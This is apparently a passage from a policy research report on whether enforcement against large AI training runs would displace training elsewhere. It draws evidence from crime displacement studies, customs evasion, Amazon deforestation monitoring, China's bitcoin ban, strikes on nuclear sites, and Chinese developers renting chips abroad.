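Crime in the control area fell by 10%, so without the extra enforcement the treated area would probably have had 180 crimes and the buffer 90. Enforcement therefore suppressed 60 crimes in the treated area, and 20 of them reappeared in the buffer. The formula gives a WDQ of −0.33, or a displacement rate of 33%. Someone who ignored the control area would see 80 fewer crimes in the treated area and 10 more in the buffer, and would estimate a rate of only 12.5%.

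The quotient is meaningful only if enforcement reduced crime in the treated area, because otherwise there was nothing to displace. A negative quotient then indicates displacement, and a positive one indicates diffusion of benefits. A quotient below −1 means that the buffer gained more crime than the treated area lost.

### Street crime

A study in Jersey City, New Jersey, focused on displacement, which most evaluations of police operations treat as a side issue. The researchers chose one area with a lot of drug dealing and violence and another with a lot of prostitution, then looked at how intensive policing affected the streets around them (Weisburd, 2010, *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*). *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006), which reports the results, found that crime did not simply move and that the most likely outcome was an improvement in nearby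 areas.

Drug dealing and prostitution are businesses, so a profit motive alone evidently doesn't make offenders move. A dealer who changes corners may lose customers who know where to find him and have to compete with dealers already there. However, the study covered only two sites in one city.

In a much broader 2009 review, Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make crimes harder or riskier to commit in particular settings. Across 574 checks for displacement or diffusion, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion in 27%. Where crime moved, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction in the treated area.

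The 26% measures how often there were signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide.

Many experiments have tested hot-spots policing, which concentrates patrols on the streets with the most crime. Braga and Weisburd (2020) write that hardly anyone now disputes that it reduces crime, although the size of the effect is less certain. Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies in 2019 and found noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder in 62 of 78 tests. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomised experiments, but nearby areas tended to benefit too. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024) reports a similar pattern across 59 tests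 of policing aimed at social and physical disorder.

### The Bogotá experiment

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test of hot-spots policing, which the researchers ran with the city of Bogotá in 2016. The experiment covered 1,919 street segments, each a stretch of road between two intersections. The city randomly chose 756 segments for extra patrols, which raised police time there from about 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. It also chose 201 segments for better lighting and cleaning, 75 of which also got extra patrols. The researchers looked for changes in crime on tens of thousands of other segments within 250 metres.

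They estimated that the two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets but that nearby streets had about 900 more than expected. The table shows the net changes for the city.

| | Estimated change | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crime | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property crime | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −786 to +250 |

The overall increase is implausible, since preventing 100 crimes is unlikely to cause 900 others. Most of it comes from an estimated increase of 0.017 crimes per segment near the extra patrols, multiplied by about 52,000 segments, so a tiny error per segment becomes a large error for the city. When the researchers counted how many treated segments were nearby, rather than only whether there were any, the estimated effect on nearby crime became slightly negative. They are more confident that the programme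 didn't greatly reduce crime. The published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

The evidence for a difference between property and violent crime is somewhat stronger: chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that motives explain the difference. A thief who sees police on one street still wants money and can steal on the next. A person the police keep out of a fight is less likely to look for another, and the mayor's office attributed 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 to fights. A developer's reasons for training a model last for months or years, so in this respect the developer resembles the thief.

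Arrests and seizures didn't increase on the streets with extra patrols, so offenders remained free to commit crimes elsewhere. Authorities closing a training site could avoid this problem by seizing its chips. If they only ordered the developer to stop, it could keep the chips and try to use them somewhere else.

Heavier enforcement at the same places may not prevent displacement either. Reported crime fell by 45.6% on the 75 segments that got both extra patrols and city services, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of the published paper. That figure is uncertain because those segments, by chance, had more crime to begin with. But the 2019 version of the study estimates that giving both to all 882 treated segments would have left the city with 664 more crimes, because crime would have risen more nearby than it fell on those segments.

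A similar experiment in Medellín also gave little evidence that benefits usually spread. In *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, Collazos, García and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned six months of extra patrols to 384 of 967 hot spots. Blattman and colleagues describe the effects there as small and the total effect on crime as very uncertain, although car thefts fell both on the targeted streets and nearby.

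### Crime that moves beyond the buffer

A buffer study can detect displacement only if the crime moves into the buffer. Studies of hot-spots policing have mostly used buffers of one or two blocks, or about 100 to 150 metres. The buffers in Bogotá were wider, but Blattman and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed crime that moved more than 500 metres away.

Distant displacement also distorts the comparison with the control area. In the earlier example, suppose 30 of the 900 later crimes in the control area had moved there from the treated area. Without them, crime in the control area would have fallen by 13%, which means enforcement suppressed 54 crimes in the treated area. Of these, 23 reappeared in the buffer and 30 in the control area, so almost all the suppressed crime moved, but the WDQ would still be −0.33.

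Many studies would struggle to detect even nearby displacement. *Measuring immediate spatial displacement*, which uses a Minneapolis experiment as its example, argues that this is because researchers usually design studies to detect a programme's main effect. The typical hot-spots study has fewer than 30 treated places in each group. Blattman and colleagues are therefore suspicious of an earlier meta-analysis in which 8 of 13 estimates of nearby effects had p-values below 0.001, a level of precision their own far larger experiment never reached.

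Criminologists have responded to the objection about distance by studying bigger areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviews 43 studies of measures covering medium-sized or large areas and finds that displacement is uncommon there too. Other research links larger police forces to less crime, which would be surprising if police only moved crime around a city. Most street offenders have little reason to travel far, so a buffer should include much of the crime that moves.

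This reply is much weaker for AI training. A developer has no particular reason to move nearby, and its best alternative may be on another continent. To measure displacement, a regulator would have to define the buffer as everywhere that chips, electricity and permission to train are available, and count the compute there. Public data on AI sites are too incomplete for this, so a large increase could go unnoticed. A control group would also be hard to find, because developers compete and would all respond to a major enforcement action.

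### Importers in the Philippines

Customs records solve part of the distance problem, because they cover all goods importers declare anywhere in a country. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, used them to study a reform in the Philippines. The government had hired private companies to inspect goods in nine exporting countries before shipment, so that importers couldn't avoid duty by understating the goods' value. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so some importers split large orders into small batches or declared a false value just below the limit.

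The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November. Shipments declared at between $500 and $2,500 from the nine countries rose sharply as a share of imports after the first change, then fell just as sharply after the second. Shipments below $500 hardly increased. Few importers split their orders any further, presumably because the packaging and paperwork would have cost too much.

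Instead, more goods went to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could import materials without paying duty or undergoing the inspections. Local informants told Yang that importers diverted some of these goods into the domestic market. Some of the shift may have been legal, since a manufacturer that moved into a zone to make goods for export no longer owed duty on its materials.

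Yang compared imports from the nine countries with imports from countries that had no inspections. The share arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group, while the share going to the zones rose by 2.7 points. The difference between these changes is not statistically significant, so Yang couldn't rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. The reform also cost the government money. The government gained about $24.6 million in duties and avoided inspection fees, but spent $28 million on extra inspections and lost $33.3 million in duties, mainly because of the shift to the zones.

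Yang's model explains why importers would abandon one method for another. Suppose an importer owes a total duty of T and evades a share s of it, using a method with a fixed cost K:

Profit = Ts − cs² − K

The constant c determines how quickly the costs of evasion, such as penalties and bribes, rise as the importer evades more. The most profitable share is T/2c, which gives a profit of T²/4c − K.

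In a hypothetical example, splitting shipments has a c of 100 and no fixed cost. Using a zone has a c of 62.5, because inspections there are lax, but a fixed cost of 20 to set up a business or find a partner. The government then raises c for splitting shipments to 200. The table shows what a small and a large importer would do.

| Duty owed (T) | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
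| 50 | Splits shipments, evades 25% | Splits shipments, evades 12.5% |
| 100 | Splits shipments, evades 50% | Uses a zone, evades 80% |

The large importer could have used a zone from the start, but its profit would have been 20 instead of the 25 it made by splitting shipments. Enforcement cuts the profit from splitting to 12.5, so the zone becomes the better choice. Once the importer has paid the fixed cost, it evades more duty than before. The small importer has too little at stake to justify the fixed cost, so enforcement reduces its evasion as intended.

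Yang's data fit this prediction. Importers shifted to the zones most for goods with high tariffs and large import volumes, where they had the most to gain. But Yang had no data on individual importers, and so used each product type's total imports to estimate how much an importer had at stake.

### Drug traffickers in Mexico

Melissa Dell's 2015 study found that tougher enforcement in Mexico also displaced drug trafficking to nearby municipalities. Blattman and colleagues, who cite the study, attribute this to traffickers' unusually strong and lasting motive.

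The Jersey City dealers also had a lasting motive, but their trade didn't simply move around the corner. Trafficking in Mexico did move, perhaps because traffickers don't need any particular town and can take another route to the border if police block one, while street dealers need to be where their customers are. The profitability of drugs is therefore not enough to predict whether enforcement will displace the trade.

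### How far the findings apply to AI developers

AI developers, like traffickers and unlike street dealers, have little need to stay near their customers. People who use a model over the internet rarely know or care where the developer trained it. Hardware limits where developers can move more than customers do. A thief can walk to another street, and a trafficker can usually find another road, but a developer needs thousands of chips and buildings with enough electricity and cooling.

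The Philippine results suggest that the richest developers would be the most likely to pay the fixed costs of switching to dispersed sites. Epoch AI's design for 23 linked sites includes $410 million for fibre and switches, which a developer could reuse for later training runs. Over five runs, the network would cost $82 million per run, although the developer would incur the dispersal penalty each time. Wealth helps less when the equipment isn't for sale. An importer needed a licence or a partner to use a zone, but a developer would need chips and might be unable to get enough of them at any price.

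Importers' use of the zones also suggests that enforcement can displace activity without dispersing it. Importers first split their orders, but when the limit became low enough they switched to a channel with few inspections. An AI developer could similarly move to a country that permits large training runs, where it could keep its chips together and avoid the dispersal penalty. The customs evidence therefore supports a prediction of relocation at least as much as one of dispersal, though the comparison would be much less useful if no such country would accept the developer.

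Developers would probably have more time to prepare than the importers did. The Philippine government changed the limits without warning, and importers still adjusted within months. Legislatures usually debate AI rules in public, which gives companies time to sign leases abroad or connect their sites before a rule takes effect. Public rules may also make diffusion of benefits less likely. A street offender who doesn't know where the extra patrols end may avoid the whole neighbourhood, but a developer's lawyers can read exactly which training runs a rule covers.

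Averages from other fields are a poor guide here because there are so few developers. The Bogotá estimates combine the decisions of many offenders, so one unusual offender hardly affects them. Only a dozen or so companies can train a frontier model, so a single company's decision could determine the result. If one company accounted for half of the suppressed training and moved all of it abroad, the displacement rate would be 50% even if every other company complied.

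## What happened when large forest clearings, bitcoin mines and nuclear sites were targeted

AI training takes place at large, visible sites, unlike street crime and smuggling, which need little equipment. Governments have acted against other activities that use such sites. Brazil used satellites to find illegal forest clearings, China banned bitcoin mining, Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants. How much of each activity continued depended partly on how easily people could split it into small pieces that worked separately.

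### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

In 2004 Brazil began policing deforestation with DETER, a satellite system that compares recent images of the Amazon with older ones. Where forest had disappeared, the country's space research institute, INPE, sent the location to Ibama, the federal environmental police. Ibama had previously relied on its own intelligence and a telephone hotline, and its officers often arrived too late. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) explains that timing mattered because officers who caught people in the act could seize or destroy their tractors, a harsher penalty than a fine.

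Annual deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell from more than 27,000 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,500 in 2012. Brazil also created protected areas and restricted farm credit in those years, so the fall alone doesn't show that enforcement worked. To isolate the effect of enforcement, Assunção and colleagues used differences in cloud cover. Clouds block the images used by DETER, the satellite alert system, so municipalities got fewer alerts and fewer visits from officers in cloudy years, for reasons unrelated to how many people wanted to clear forest there. After controlling for rainfall and temperature, they estimated from 521 municipalities that halving enforcement would increase deforestation by 44%. They found no sign that clearing had moved into neighbouring areas.

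DETER's satellite could only detect clearings larger than 25 hectares. Assunção, Gandour and colleagues (2015) found in *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size* that smaller clearings made up less than a quarter of the deforested area in 2002 but more than half in the early 2010s. Landowners seem to have learned the limit and stayed under it.

But the share of small clearings could rise without any increase in their area. If they still made up about a quarter of the total at the 2004 peak, they covered about 6,800 square kilometres that year. In 2012 they made up half the total, or about 2,300 square kilometres. Their area therefore probably fell by around two-thirds, while the area of large clearings fell by almost 90%.

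The higher share could mean either that large landowners switched to small patches to avoid detection by the satellite, or that they stopped clearing while small farmers carried on as before. To find out which, Assunção and colleagues matched the clearings to the boundaries of about 71,000 registered properties in two states, Mato Grosso and Pará.

| Share of clearing on registered properties | Mato Grosso | Pará |
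|---|---|---|
| Large properties, 2002 | About 70% | 60% |
| Large properties, 2012 | About 70% | About 40% |
| Small properties, 2002 | Under 10% | 15% |
| Small properties, 2012 | Under 10% | About 40% |

In Mato Grosso, large landowners still did most of the clearing, but in smaller patches, which is consistent with avoiding detection. In Pará, much of the change was in who cleared the land. Small farmers there had already done more than 60% of their clearing in patches under 25 hectares in 2002, so the alerts rarely affected them. They reduced their clearing by 69% over the decade, while large landowners reduced theirs by more than 90%.

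Large landowners in Mato Grosso also cut their total clearing by more than 90%, so even there the switch to small patches replaced only a little of the clearing that enforcement and other policies had stopped. However, the evidence has a large gap, because by 2012 less than a quarter of the clearing in either state was on registered properties, and landowners who intended to clear forest had good reason not to register.

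A regulator could misread AI training in the same way. If the share of training at small sites rose after a crackdown, large developers might have dispersed their runs, or they might have stopped training while start-ups continued. To tell these apart, the regulator would need to know who used the small sites before and after the crackdown.

### Clearings that the official maps left out

INPE's annual deforestation figures come from a more detailed system, PRODES. It leaves out clearings under 6.25 hectares, dry forests, and forests that have regrown after being cleared. These gaps mattered mainly to scientists until 2008, when Brazil began using PRODES for enforcement. The government restricted credit in municipalities with a lot of deforestation and matched the maps to property records to identify owners.

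*Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compared PRODES with Global Forest Change, a University of Maryland dataset that no one used to punish landowners. The table shows roughly how much forest loss each recorded in an average year.

| | 2002–2008 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| PRODES | 19,000 km² | 5,000 km² |
| Global Forest Change | 20,000 km² | 10,000 km² |

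The two deforestation maps agreed closely until the government began using one of them, PRODES, for enforcement. Richards and colleagues estimate that almost 9,000 square kilometres of clearing shifted to places or patch sizes that PRODES doesn't cover. The gap between the maps was widest in the soybean and cattle regions, where landowners had hired mapping experts to register their properties. These experts would have known which land the official maps left out.

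PRODES recorded 12,000 square kilometres of clearing in 2008 and about 5,000 in each of the next five years, a total of 35,000 less than if clearing had stayed at the 2008 level. If enforcement caused all of that reduction, the estimate implies that roughly 26% of the suppressed clearing reappeared where PRODES did not detect it. If enforcement caused only part of it, the displacement rate was higher. Either way, forest loss fell by about half in the dataset that landowners had no reason to avoid.

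The cloud study has the same weakness. It measured deforestation with PRODES, so it could not distinguish a landowner who switched to clearing five-hectare patches from one who stopped clearing.

Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues replied in *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?* (2017) that the analysis behind this finding was biased and not very robust. Two of them had helped develop INPE's monitoring system, so they knew the data well but also had a reason to defend the system. Richards's team stood by the finding in *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance* (2017).

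Avoidance of enforcement probably explains part of the shift to small clearings in the Amazon, but its share is very uncertain. *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues, 2018) found that across the whole Amazon, clearings of 50 to 100 hectares became half as common between 2001–2007 and 2008–2014, while those under one hectare became about 31% more common. The increase is not statistically significant, but it appeared in almost every Amazonian country, including Bolivia, where enforcement was weaker. In the Guianas, small clearings rose and fell with the price of gold. Global Forest Change may also count forest fires as clearing. It recorded about 34% less deforestation than PRODES in 2001–2003 and 72% more in 2012–2014, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the datasets rather than avoidance.

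Some clearing also moved to other countries. Kalamandeen and colleagues found that forest loss outside Brazil rose by 35% between the two periods. They suggest that some soybean growers moved to Bolivia after a 2006 industry agreement not to buy soy from newly deforested land in the Brazilian Amazon.

### Smaller clearings, sharper images

INPE responded to the shrinking clearings by building a new version of its alert system. *DETER-B* (Diniz, Souza and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2013 test using images with a resolution of 56 metres instead of 250. Clearings under 25 hectares, which the old system couldn't detect, made up 80% of the new system's detections and 45% of the area it mapped. After 2015, clearings as small as about three hectares triggered alerts.

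A landowner who wanted to clear 100 hectares without triggering an alert would have needed four patches under the old limit and 34 under the new one. Better detection of small AI sites would similarly increase the number of sites a developer needed. The extra sites would be a greater burden for the developer than for the landowner, because the dispersal penalty rises with the number of copies of the model, while a cleared patch can feed cattle whether or not the owner clears another.

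Brazil still took more than a decade to close most of the gap. *Beyond the reporting of disturbed areas* (Leal Filho, Alves and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring should also cover forest degradation, which damages a forest without removing it completely.

A forest clearing usually stays visible for years, so researchers could go back to old satellite images and find clearings that the alerts had missed. AI regulators could not find missed training runs this way, because a run leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph once the chips are used for other work. Unless someone kept records or talked, regulators might never learn how many runs had escaped detection.

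### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds a solution earns new bitcoins. Large mines are similar to AI data centres, since operators of both fill buildings with expensive chips and look for cheap electricity. China had most of the world's mining until its government moved to stop it in May and June 2021.

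The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of bitcoin mining from data supplied by mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and split the earnings. The table shows China's recorded share.

| Month | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July 2021 | 0% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The first two figures, from Caixin Global's *US Replaces China as World's Biggest Bitcoin Miner* (2021), show that much of the decline came before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) makes the same point. A country's share can also fall because mining grows faster elsewhere, so a drop in share doesn't show how many machines stopped.

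Worldwide bitcoin mining fell by 38% after China's crackdown and recovered by 20% in July and August 2021, according to Citi Newsroom. If the 20% is growth from the lowest point, about a third of the lost capacity was running again within two months. The Cambridge researchers took this as a sign that miners had moved some of their machines from China to other countries. The US share of mining more than doubled between April and August. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* (2022) reports that by January 2022 the US had 37.84% and Kazakhstan 13.22%, and that worldwide mining had recovered to a new record.

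China's ban on bitcoin mining did a good deal to reduce financial risk at home, if that was its aim, but it reduced mining worldwide for only a few months. It's hard to say how much of the later growth came from displaced machines and how much from new ones that miners would have bought anyway.

The reported zero was almost certainly wrong, because miners could hardly have removed every machine by July and brought back a fifth of the world's capacity by the end of the year. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022) reports a likelier explanation, that miners used foreign proxies to hide their location until they thought it safe to stop. Some machines that appeared to have moved abroad may therefore never have left China, and if so, other countries' reported shares for the summer of 2021 would have been too high.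 The data also cover only the pools that cooperate with Cambridge.

Searches found no Cambridge estimate for China later than January 2022, so the series can't show whether covert mining has since grown or shrunk. The 21% figure is also uncertain because some miners may have kept using proxies.

Bitcoin mining is a poor guide to dispersed training because mining machines need almost no communication with each other. Each receives a short description of the current puzzle, tries its own guesses and reports any that succeed, so a hundred thousand machines can do the same work in a hundred buildings as in one. But machines training an AI model must repeatedly exchange updates to bring their copies of the model back into agreement.

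In the earlier worked example, a mining operation would have a dispersal penalty of 1 for any number of sites. If it had the same value and costs as the training run, a hundred sites, and a 2% chance of losing each one, its expected payoff would be 190. The training run's payoff was 44 when inspectors could close only the sites they found, and −380 when finding one site exposed them all. A miner whose site closes also keeps what it has already earned, while a developer needs to finish the model.

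Covert mining in China is therefore evidence of what happens when an activity loses almost nothing by dispersing. It suggests that a ban, even by a powerful state, won't eliminate such an activity, but it is weak evidence about whether dispersed training would survive. Moving mining machines abroad is a closer parallel to a developer relocating a whole cluster, though the developer would have to get its chips out of the country and find another country with enough electricity.

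### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

Companies usually obey a government that can seize their property. States are harder to coerce, and nuclear programmes show how two of them responded to bombing.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor under construction near Baghdad. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack set off a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons.

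The secret programme relied on enriched uranium. *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, recounts that the programme's size surprised UN inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War. The strike had removed the site that outsiders were watching, and its apparent success may have made them less alert to what replaced it.

In the earlier model, the attack on Osirak raised k, because Iraq's new route required it to spend more for the same result. The attack also seems to have raised V, the value that Saddam Hussein's government placed on having a bomb. The worked example held V fixed, which is reasonable for a company facing a fine but less so for a state under attack. If an attack raised V from 300 to 450, dispersing across eight sites would be worthwhile as long as inspectors had less than a 7.4% chance of finding each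 one, compared with 4.4% before.

This is a single case, and no one can know whether Iraq would have started a weapons programme later without the attack. By some accounts the reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, so Iraq may have lost less than it appeared to. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the wider record, says limited strikes may halt a programme for a time. But it warns that a state with advanced capabilities may intensify its efforts, and that attacks can drive a programme underground and create a false sense of security.

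### Iran since June 2025

Iran prepared for an attack by building one of its enrichment plants, Fordow, inside a mountain, an approach known as hardening. The plant stayed in one place and rivals knew where it was, but it was much harder to destroy.

Over 12 days in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow, and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. Before then, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). By mid-November 2026, Iran still hadn't allowed inspectors to return to any of the bombed sites. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, had damaged nuclear facilities again.

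The IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for a bomb. Its head, Rafael Grossi, has said this would be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The agency says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, but that isn't evidence of diversion. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile hadn't moved from near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

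The bombing's effect on inspections is clearer at a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Seventeen months later, the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

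No one can calculate a displacement rate from the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Iran may have moved nothing, or it may have rebuilt part of its programme elsewhere. The strikes destroyed much of the programme but also left outsiders knowing much less about what remains. Iran has told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it won't discuss new inspections while the US president threatens further attacks. A government that bombed one declared AI site could likewise lose access to all the others, and with it the easiest way to find out whether training had moved there.

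The few hundred kilograms of uranium that survived the bombing took years to produce but fit into a small number of containers. The AI equivalent is a saved copy of a partly trained model, which is even easier to move.

AI chips would be harder to replace than centrifuges, which favours the attacker. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but very few countries can make advanced AI chips. Burying a site also works less well for AI than for enrichment. A frontier data centre needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant and would have to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat, even from inside a mountain. Rock could protect the site from bombs, but the cooling equipment outside would still reveal it, and an attacker could target that equipment or the power supply instead.

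### Threatening AI projects with sabotage

Some strategists want to use the threat of such attacks to restrain AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting to be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state might decide not to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded.

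The proposal arranges the possible attacks from mild to severe:

1. Covert sabotage that the victim may not recognise as an attack.
2. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, including the deletion of code.
3. Physical attacks on particular data centres or power plants.
4. Large-scale attacks on many data centres, or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up in such a standoff by default, and says it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. Training at one giant site makes both easier, because a rival can find the site in satellite images and needs to hit only one target. A state that wanted to escape the threat of sabotage would therefore have a reason to change where and how it trains.

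Dispersal would make physical attacks much harder. An attacker would have to hit about 12 large data centres to destroy half the capacity of Epoch AI's 23-site network. That would no longer be a limited strike but the most severe kind of attack on the list, and the rival might doubt that anyone would risk a war to carry it out. The threat would then deter the rival much less, even though all 23 sites would be visible from space.

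Dispersing a training run could, however, make it more vulnerable to cyberattacks. The sites use the same software and keep exchanging updates, so a corrupted update from one could spread to the others. More sites also mean more staff and network connections through which an attacker might get in. A state that mainly feared cyberattacks would probably do better to keep its chips at one closely guarded site.

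*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if such protection made frontier projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, which it considers dangerously unstable. Dispersal would then be most useful to a state, since it protects best against missiles. A state might therefore first harden its largest site against hackers, then spread its chips over several sites as the threat of bombing grew.

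Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't seem to have published a direct reply to the objection that MAIM would encourage dispersal. The nearest answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that states would have to keep themselves vulnerable on purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their defences against each other's missiles. An AI version could limit how far states buried, defended or divided their training sites. The paper also recommends better cyberweapons, so that states wouldn't need missiles, as well as inspections and off-switches that rivals would control jointly.

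It also advises states to put large data centres in remote areas, so that an attack is less likely to kill civilians. Hiding a run at many 10-megawatt sites would instead put computing near civilians, because the sites would be least conspicuous among hospitals, hotels and offices. A rival that found them would have to choose between bombing a city and letting the run continue.

A promise not to disperse would be harder to verify than the missile defence treaty was. Missile defences needed large radars that each side could watch from space, whereas inspectors would have to establish that a country had no small hidden sites. Companies already link sites to get enough electricity, so a rival also couldn't tell from the buildings alone whether a state was preparing to survive an attack. The treaty itself lasted only as long as both sides wanted it, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

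Deterrence could still work against a state that dispersed its training, if its rivals wanted delay more than a complete halt. The dispersal penalty of 1.5 in the earlier example would delay a 90-day run by 45 days without an attack, but only if the state had no spare chips. Its rivals would also need to know that the run was under way, and they might not know if it was spread across small sites.

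## Where AI computing has moved under pressure so far

AI companies have already had to work around US export controls on chips, restrictions on building data centres and shortages of electricity. These limits affected the same companies, chips and buildings that an order to stop a training run would, so they are a closer guide to its effects than street crime or uranium enrichment. However, most of these limits left companies a legal alternative. Most of the computing known to have moved went to large sites in other countries.

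### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. For the next four years, a Chinese company could apparently still rent those chips in a third country and use them over the internet, which is known as remote access. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest language models this way. According to Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, they leased capacity from non-Chinese operators in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The shift had been under way since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

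These accounts rely on unnamed sources, who said only parts of the large training runs took place abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, says the two companies seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in South-East Asia.

Chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute by November 2026, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. Among clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, the share was a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk warns that these numbers are only illustrative. In April, it had put the share of all compute at more than a third.

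IFP's separate estimate is similar. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that IFP put rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million. IFP expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million out of a total of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, so renting would have supplied more than two-fifths of the growth. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

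Most of the rented compute that researchers have located is at very large sites. Among the overseas data centres in Epoch AI's database that probably have Chinese tenants, ChinaTalk found about 94% of the compute at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Tracked capacity in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The three Johor sites must therefore hold more than 200,000 each on average. Epoch AI finds large sites more easily than small ones, so 94% is probably too high for all rented compute. Even so, the growth in those ten months equals more than half of ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million.

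A much smaller move involved about 300 servers. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. If each server had eight chips, a common design, their employer had rented about 2,400 chips. If these were H100s running at 40% of peak for 90 days, they could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of what GPT-4 needed. The servers used only a few megawatts, but they were all in one data centre, so the developer relocated its training without dispersing it.

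In the same case, the engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program for the move, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left China. The developer first rented from the data centre through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit customers more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian company instead, but the computing stayed where it was.

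Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, and Carnegie thinks some probably do. But it expects most to prefer third countries, because US agencies have more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home. If Carnegie is right, developers may move their computing to avoid surveillance even before anyone tells them to stop.

### The US rule on remote access

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, restricted this kind of renting. BIS said in a press release (2026) that it aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on chips.

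According to Morrison Foerster's legal guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier has needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. The limit for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. ChinaTalk puts this at about 760 H100s, which would draw less than a megawatt. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a developer can't avoid it merely by spreading its rented chips over several connected sites.

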